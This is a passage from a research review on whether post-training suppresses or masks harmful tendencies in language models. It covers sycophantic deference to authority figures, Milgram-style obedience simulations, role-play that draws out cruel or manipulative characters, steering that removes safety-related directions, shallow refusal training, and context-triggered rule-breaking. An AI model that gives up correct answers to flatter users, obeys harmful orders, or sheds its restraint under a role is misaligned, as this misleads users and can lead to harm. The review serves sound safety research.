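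The study's extra challenges, which do name a wrong answer, also allow a rare comparison between speakers. The SFT version of Tülu 3 dropped a correct answer 13% of the time when "someone" thought another answer might be right, but 99% of the time when an expert said it definitely was. After DPO, the figures were 6% and 78%, and in the final model they were 12% and 89%. The expert also expresses more certainty, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the expert's status. But the difference was largest after SFT, so preference training didn't create it.

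### Base models that barely yield

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the study that found deference in every base model. They gave the base and tuned versions of five models identical prompts with seven types of misleading cue. Some cues were a user's suggested answer, and others were distracting facts, wrongly solved examples or an earlier wrong answer attributed to the model. They counted how often each model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it.

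| Model | Flips in base model | Flips in tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the base models almost never flipped, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates this weakness. The exception was Qwen2.5, and they point out that its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. The base model may have learned to behave like an assistant before any post-training, though their experiment can't test this.

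None of the seven cues comes from an expert or a superior, so the study provides little direct evidence about deference to authority. It is still relevant because a base model that ignores all suggestions couldn't defer to anybody.

Separating push from flips, as Yao and colleagues suggest, doesn't reconcile the two studies very well, because the studies also disagree about flips. In Yao and colleagues' results, the tuned models flipped less often than their base models when a claim came before the question. Differences in firmness can't explain this disagreement, since base models are less firm and should flip more easily.

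The format is a more likely reason. A model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, and the table gives the number of flips, not their share of those questions. Some base models respond to unfamiliar instructions by choosing the same label every time. In a test by Yang and colleagues, models judged whether people who posted online about a conflict were at fault. The online community had blamed the writer of every post used. The SmolLM3 base model sided with the writer in 0.2% of cases and the OLMo 3 base model in 99.7%. If a base model kept choosing one letter, it would record very few flips however the user phrased the question. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened with the misleading cues, but the number of questions each base model first answered correctly would help settle whether it did.

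### What remains unexplained

The Llama 3.1 base model appears in five comparisons from four studies, which together suggest how much the method matters. The tuned version is Tülu 3 for the rebuttals and Llama 3.1 Instruct elsewhere. The last row comes from *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), which tested wrong claims attributed to authority figures.

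| What the model faced | Base model | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cues (Gupta and colleagues) | 11 flips | About 5,950 flips |
| A bare objection (Yao and colleagues) | Dropped at most 20% of answers in any group | Dropped more at every level of firmness |
| An objection naming a wrong answer (Yao and colleagues) | Switched on about half | Switched on nearly all |
| Rebuttals naming a wrong answer (Yang and colleagues) | Gave way in 59% | Gave way in 46% |
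| One authority's wrong claim after the question (*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*) | Sycophantic in 60% | Sycophantic in 85% |

The last row is the most relevant to authority. It suggests that a base model already defers a good deal and that post-training adds to this. The older Llama 3.0 shows the same pattern, with rates of 36% before tuning and 76% after. When several authorities made the wrong claim, the rates were about 61% before tuning and 91–96% after. These results fit the view that post-training adds deference better than they fit the nearly constant push that Yao and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1. Both experiments put a claim and a question in one prompt, so the difference between claims and conversations can't explain the conflict.

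How researchers handle garbled answers is another source of uncertainty. In the personal-advice benchmark, Yang and colleagues removed answers that were incoherent or off-topic, which left only 15–48% of the base models' answers. For OLMo 3's base model, this raised the share of answers that validated the user's feelings from 26% to 47% on one set of questions. Removing garbled answers is reasonable, because nonsense can't be sycophantic and keeping it makes the base model look more independent than it is. But the remaining answers may come from easier or more familiar prompts.

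Even the finding about bare objections doesn't hold for every base model. According to the review by Yao and colleagues, Rifo Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped their answers about half the time. Smaller models may drop their answers more easily, or the difference may come from how the researchers presented the conversation. Testing both sets of base models with the same prompt format could distinguish between these explanations.

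The evidence is clearest on three points. Base models can distinguish a professor from an unreliable stranger, at least slightly. SFT is often enough to make a model give up correct answers in a conversation. Preference training can then increase or reduce this tendency, depending on the data. Researchers still dispute how much post-training adds to an authority's influence, even for a single well-studied model.

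### From a wrong answer to a harmful order

Accepting a professor's wrong answer is very different from giving someone an electric shock. The professor's claim is evidence about the answer, so a model can accept it simply because professors are usually right. An order to continue is not evidence that continuing is harmless, and Milgram's participants could obey while believing the shocks were extremely painful. A wrong quiz answer also harms no one, and safety training gives a model little reason to refuse to give one.

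A model that is easily talked out of facts can still refuse a harmful order. In tests by Blank and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave up 45% of its correct answers when merely challenged, and 91% when an expert named a wrong answer. Yet Llama 3.1 8B rarely gave the last shock in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment. Another model might defend its answers well but carry out whatever its instructions require.

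Researchers could bridge the gap with a series of tasks that changes one thing at a time. In the cold-storage scenario described earlier, the tasks might be:

1. The supervisor says that a stock count is 40, although the records show 42, and the model states the correct count.
2. The supervisor orders the operator to enter 40 in the log.
3. The supervisor orders the operator to lower the temperature of an empty room against the written procedure.
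4. The supervisor gives the same order with a colleague inside the room.

The first task measures belief, the second and third measure obedience when no one is hurt, and the fourth measures obedience when someone is. Researchers could give all four tasks to each OLMo-2 checkpoint. If SFT increased the supervisor's influence on the first three tasks but not on the fourth, the model would have learned to defer without becoming more willing to hurt people. If SFT increased that influence on all four, the quiz results would be a useful warning about harmful obedience.

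For orders, the gap is the log odds of refusing when nobody gives an order, and the push is how much an order reduces those log odds. In the earlier invented example, an order multiplied the odds of lowering the temperature by 9 in the base model and by 36 in the tuned model, so the pushes are 2.2 and 3.6. The gaps are 0 and 2.2, and the tuned model's is larger because it was more reluctant when nobody gave an order.

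Models may respond differently to a supervisor who speaks as the user than to one the user quotes. A quoted professor who "insisted" on an answer swayed models less than one who "said" it, but a user who insisted on an answer swayed them more than one who only thought it was right. Milgram's increasingly forceful prods might therefore work better when the supervisor speaks as the user. The effect of credentials may also depend on who is speaking. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models may discount users who call themselves experts, since anyone can do so, but give more weight to a physician's opinion reported by someone else. Experiments should give each order both ways, directly from the user and as a quotation, and include a control that mentions the next setting without telling anyone to use it.

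In separate runs, the researchers should also ask each checkpoint whether the colleague is in danger. If the supervisor's order changes the answer to "no", the model may be lowering the temperature because it has accepted a false claim about the cold. If the answer stays "yes" and the model lowers the temperature anyway, the result is much closer to what Milgram observed.

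## Whether role-play and changes inside the model bring back earlier behaviour

A tuned model that turns cruel when a user tells it to play a cruel guard may only be following instructions, so its cruelty isn't necessarily evidence of masking. Under the masking account, the model should return to roughly what its own base model does with the same prompt.

### Separating masking from following instructions

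The test measures the base model and the tuned model, each with and without the role. These invented figures show how often each model writes an abusive act.

| Invented case | Base, no role | Base, with role | Tuned, no role | Tuned, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 30% | 80% | 2% | 78% |
| Suppression | 30% | 80% | 2% | 17% |
| Following instructions | 30% | 40% | 2% | 90% |

The role makes the tuned model far more abusive in every row. In the masking row, training hardly changes the odds of abuse when the role is present (4 to 1 before training, about 3.5 to 1 after). The suppression row is the earlier example of the brutal guard, where training cut the odds equally with and without the role. In the last row, the tuned model is much more abusive than its base model was with the same role. Training has made it better at acting out whatever description it gets, so its abuse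 is not a return of earlier behaviour.

A role that gives only a position, such as "the guard on the night shift", contains no instruction to be cruel, so any cruelty must have another source. Researchers also need to test a role with a harmless trait, such as a guard who hums all the time, because tuned models may respond less to descriptions of any kind.

Some evidence suggests that role-play and changes inside the model do bring back earlier behaviour. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well base and tuned versions of three models predicted the next answer from a task description and a few examples, such as one person's survey answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, tuning improved results more often than it worsened them. The researchers suggest that tuning may give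 models strong expectations that context does not easily override.

A tuned model could therefore play a cruel role less fully than its base model without having any specific restraint on cruelty. If it took up the humming as readily as the base model but not the cruelty, the restraint would be specific to cruelty. The problem may be smaller for simple roles, because following a blunt instruction to be cruel is easier than predicting a stranger's survey answers. The selfish persona in the 120-pair study and the guard personalities in the prison simulations were both tested without some of these controls.

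### A kind teacher in Milgram's experiment

*Assessing Social Alignment*, which first appeared in December 2024, added a line describing the teacher's personality to the Milgram document written by Aher and colleagues. The table shows the average stage at which the teacher stopped in a later version of the study, with 50 runs for each personality.

| Model | No personality | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
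|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |

In the first version, every valid run with a least agreeable GPT-4o teacher scored exactly 36, so the scale seems to end at 36 rather than at Milgram's 30. An average of 29.4 therefore doesn't mean the typical teacher stopped at the second-last switch, and it can't be converted into an obedience rate.

People show the opposite pattern. In a 2015 study by Laurent Bègue and colleagues, more agreeable participants gave stronger shocks, perhaps because refusing would have meant confronting the person in charge. The simulation paper concludes that prompting a model with a personality doesn't reliably make it behave like people with that personality. It suggests that the models treat agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher is.

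This result gives masking little support. The role that changed GPT-4o's behaviour most made the teacher gentler, whereas under the masking account, roles should remove restraint. But the teacher with no personality already went so far that an unkind one could go at most about seven stages further. The teacher with no personality was also a character in a story, so the study never measured how GPT-4o acts as itself. And if the prompt describes a teacher as unkind, his continuing to give shocks fits that description.

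The researchers also compared GPT-4o's releases from May and August 2024. The August release was less violent overall and much more sensitive to the "most agreeable" description. They infer that post-training can change how a model responds to a personality. This follows if both releases came from the same pretraining. The difference between the releases also means that the 5.5 may be specific to one of them. In the first version of the study, the most agreeable teacher stopped at 16.2 on average.

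### How much the character adds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, turned 40 short stories and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each one partway through the plot, and had six tuned models play the characters from there. To test the effect of the role, they also asked the model to make each important decision again without the character's personality and goals, leaving only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated each choice on a five-step scale, with giving way at one end and crossing a line by force, threat, coercion, theft or deception at the other.

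The judge also decided, without seeing the choice, what the personality called for. It judged that the personality called for crossing a line in 17.5% of the 2,824 decisions analysed. In those decisions, the characters crossed the line 80% of the time and the same models without the personality did so 66% of the time, so the personality added only 14 percentage points. The story so far may explain much of the 66%, because it still contained everything the character had done before the researchers removed the personality.

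When the personality called for a different choice from the model's default, the default was more often the milder one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the personality determines who the character is, while the model limits how far the character will go. The limit is fairly loose, since characters crossed the line in four out of five cases that called for it. Without base models for comparison, we can't tell whether training set the limit.

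Thirty-nine of the 40 human-written originals resolve their central conflict, but only seven of the 240 simulated versions ended with a character achieving a goal. Characters in the simulations mostly waited and avoided anything irreversible. This rough comparison suggests that tuned models write tamer characters than human authors do, although all the simulations ran on the same software, which could have slowed the plots.

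Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found a similar shortfall when tuned models played 800 fictional characters. A judge model scored each performance for faithfulness, and the average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced manipulation with plain aggression.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. Models having had less practice with rare character types is a poor alternative explanation. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, but egoists make up 27.5%, more than the paragons, and the largest drop came between flawed characters and egoists. A base model might still be worse at writing schemers than honest people, but nobody seems to have tested this.

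Both studies are evidence against a simple version of masking, in which the right role restores all of the earlier behaviour. But a model that substitutes crude aggression for subtle manipulation could still write a very abusive prison guard.

### Directions inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the direction for a feature, researchers average the activations over many prompts that have the feature, do the same for prompts that lack it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1.

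Adding a multiple of this direction, v, while the model writes is called *steering*. Researchers can also remove the direction from an activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far h extends along v. For example, if h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 7. Removing v's direction from h leaves h′ = h − 7v = (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't extend along v. If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction probably helps to cause that behaviour. Removing a direction that only accompanies the behaviour may have no effect.

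Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used this method to study deference. They first added a note to trivia questions saying that a verified source had confirmed a wrong answer. In seven of the eight tuned models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had previously got right.

The researchers then fitted three directions. The source direction separates prompts with the note from prompts without it. The user direction separates prompts in which the user claims to be an expert from prompts in which the user does not. The assistant direction separates the model's usual character from other characters it can play. The table shows how removing each direction changed the rate at which models followed the wrong source, in percentage points.

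| Direction removed | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | OLMo-3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −77.5 | −64.3 |
| User | −10.8 | −9.4 | 0.0 |
| Assistant | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

In these three models, deference to a source evidently doesn't depend on the direction that marks the assistant character. If so, there is little reason to expect deference to disappear when the model plays another character. Other models gave different results. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference by 70 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. In Gemma 4, the fitted direction tracked the note but had no reliable effect on behaviour.

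The source and user directions are also less separate than they appear in the table. They point almost the same way, and in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a mistaken user by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction (34 points).

These results don't show which stage of training created the deference. Pretraining is a plausible origin, since base models already rank sources to some extent. But post-training could also teach a model to trust search results and documents without making that trust part of the assistant's character, so the added-deference account remains possible in this form. The more specific idea that models defer because the assistant is a deferential character looks doubtful, though this conclusion is tentative because a character may involve much more than one direction.

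*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) offers a hint that pretraining matters. The researchers gave 11 models wrong answers endorsed by people of different ranks. On medical exam questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 points of accuracy when a first-year medical student endorsed the wrong answer and 36 when a board-certified physician did. They then fitted a direction from correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no job titles in the text. Subtracting this direction made a model less easily misled by someone labelled an expert. The model had apparently linked titles with ways of writing, which it could have learned from ordinary text.

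### The assistant as one character among many

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced the assistant direction that Kumar and Chopra adapted. They had three tuned models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared each model's activations with those from its normal replies. The characters' activations differed mainly in how closely they resembled the assistant's, which were near one end of the range.

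Lu and colleagues tested whether this axis predates post-training by steering two base models with it and having them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that base models could already write.

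The researchers also measured how well models stay in character, using simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or editing, but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question next, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so leaving the assistant character allows other behaviour but doesn't determine what it will be.

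Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties models to the assistant character. When they kept activations within their normal range along the axis, harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's character fell by nearly 60%, with no measurable loss of ability. This supports the masking account's view that a model can leave its assistant character. It doesn't show that the model goes back to behaving like the base model, because the study didn't measure how often base models would have given harmful replies.

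Long conversations can also draw a model out of an assigned role. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that over as many as 102 rounds of dialogue, models given a character drifted back towards their default behaviour, including their default handling of unsafe requests. So length alone doesn't bring out hidden behaviour. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was.

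A Milgram run consists mostly of short, repetitive requests to carry on with a task, and models stayed closest to the assistant persona when they were given tasks. The learner's cries might move the model away from that persona. But if the model stays close to it until the last button, its obedience comes from the assistant persona rather than another character.

### Traits that form early in pretraining

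*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that post-training leaves earlier traits in place. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The researchers fitted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Since these were base models, they described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text.

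Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining but kept changing, and the earliest ones pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones. Vectors from the base model still affected the fully trained assistant. SFT made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, while the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell only at DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the trait and post-training only adjusts its "volume". They found broadly similar results in Apertus 8B, except that most of the evil vectors from its pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned version.

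The evidence doesn't fully support the volume metaphor. Steering measures how much a model's behaviour changes when researchers intervene inside it, not how it behaves on its own. The two can change in opposite directions. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo-3 harder to steer towards sycophancy but also made it give up more correct answers in response to bare challenges.

The suppression account is also consistent with a direction for evil persisting after safety training. A model needs some representation of cruelty to recognize a cruel order and refuse it. Safety training could make cruel acts very rare in every setting while leaving that representation intact.

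*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) directly compares a base model and a tuned model on one trait related to power, wealth-seeking. Its method brings out a persona by keeping only the connections most active for it. With four versions of the method, the base Llama 2 13B showed wealth-seeking in 54.5% to 66% of cases and the tuned model in 59% to 70.5%. The tuned model scored at least as high with every version, as we would expect if tuning masks the trait. But the comparison doesn't include either model's wealth-seeking without the intervention, so we can't tell whether tuning had reduced it in the first place.

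Refusal seems to have changed more than these traits did. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already refuse some harmful requests, but that post-training changes the direction associated with refusal, and the base model's direction has limited effect on the tuned model. Post-training therefore does more than strengthen or weaken existing traits.

### How far into a reply refusal training reaches

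Refusal training might work well and still leave most of the base model's behaviour unchanged if it mainly affects how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave to each token of harmful text. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

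The researchers also gave the base models the opening words of a refusal to continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the words, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so training mostly had to make them start one. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is due to the training examples. People rarely write an answer that begins harmfully and then refuses, and a model that has learned to refuse at once seldom begins a harmful answer that raters could mark down.

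If restraint is strongest at the start of a reply, the same model could look suppressed in one experiment and masked in another, depending on how far into a reply the harmful act comes. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's shock experiment, every button press came at the start of a new reply, where refusal training has the most influence. In a long prison story written as a single reply, the first cruel act might come hundreds of words in, where the tuned model most resembles its base.

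*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that the tokens base models still favoured more than tuned models did were mostly punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm become clearer further into a harmful reply, so a model may still detect harm when it becomes less restrained.

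Safety training can also affect later parts of a response. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reduced the log-probability of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as much as standard DPO did. OpenAI has also changed its approach. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it trained o3 to refuse harmful requests but trained GPT-5 Thinking on whether its whole output was safe. Results from Llama 2 may therefore be a poor guide to current assistants.

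A refusal in words also doesn't guarantee a refusal in action. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open-weight models that could call a search tool. In 33.6% of the cases where a model made a harmful call, it then declined the request in writing in the same turn. Training models on written refusals only sometimes reduced harmful calls. Like Milgram's participants, a model can protest and still comply, so obedience experiments should score what it does with the button separately from what it writes.

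### Weighing masking against suppression

Training itself might also teach a model to behave differently in different settings. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a set of written rules, then rewarded it for breaking one of them in particular contexts. The model learned to break the rule in those contexts but kept some of its earlier good conduct in others. A tuned model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in a role may have learned that difference during post-training, for instance because raters gave convincing villains high scores. Its bad behaviour would then look like base-model behaviour that safety training had only masked, even though it didn't come from the base model.

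The evidence rules out only the most extreme form of suppression, in which training erases harmful traits, because tuned models can still represent those traits and play characters who threaten and deceive. Full masking also looks unlikely, because tuned models tend to soften the worst characters even when the prompt asks for them. The most plausible answer is probably that post-training reduces abuse in most settings, but by less when the model is playing a role. No study of abuse or obedience seems to have made all four measurements needed to confirm this, so the size of the difference is unknown.

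OLMo-3 7B would be a good model for a first attempt because its base version, training checkpoints and persona vectors already exist. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same prison story, without specifying the guard's personality, and record how abusive the guard is and how far the activations extend along the evil direction. They would not need to steer the model. If the role moved the tuned model as far along that direction as it moved the base model, and the guard became about as abusive, that would be strong evidence of masking. If the activations moved as far but the guard stayed restrained, the model would be representing cruelty without acting on it, as the suppression account allows.
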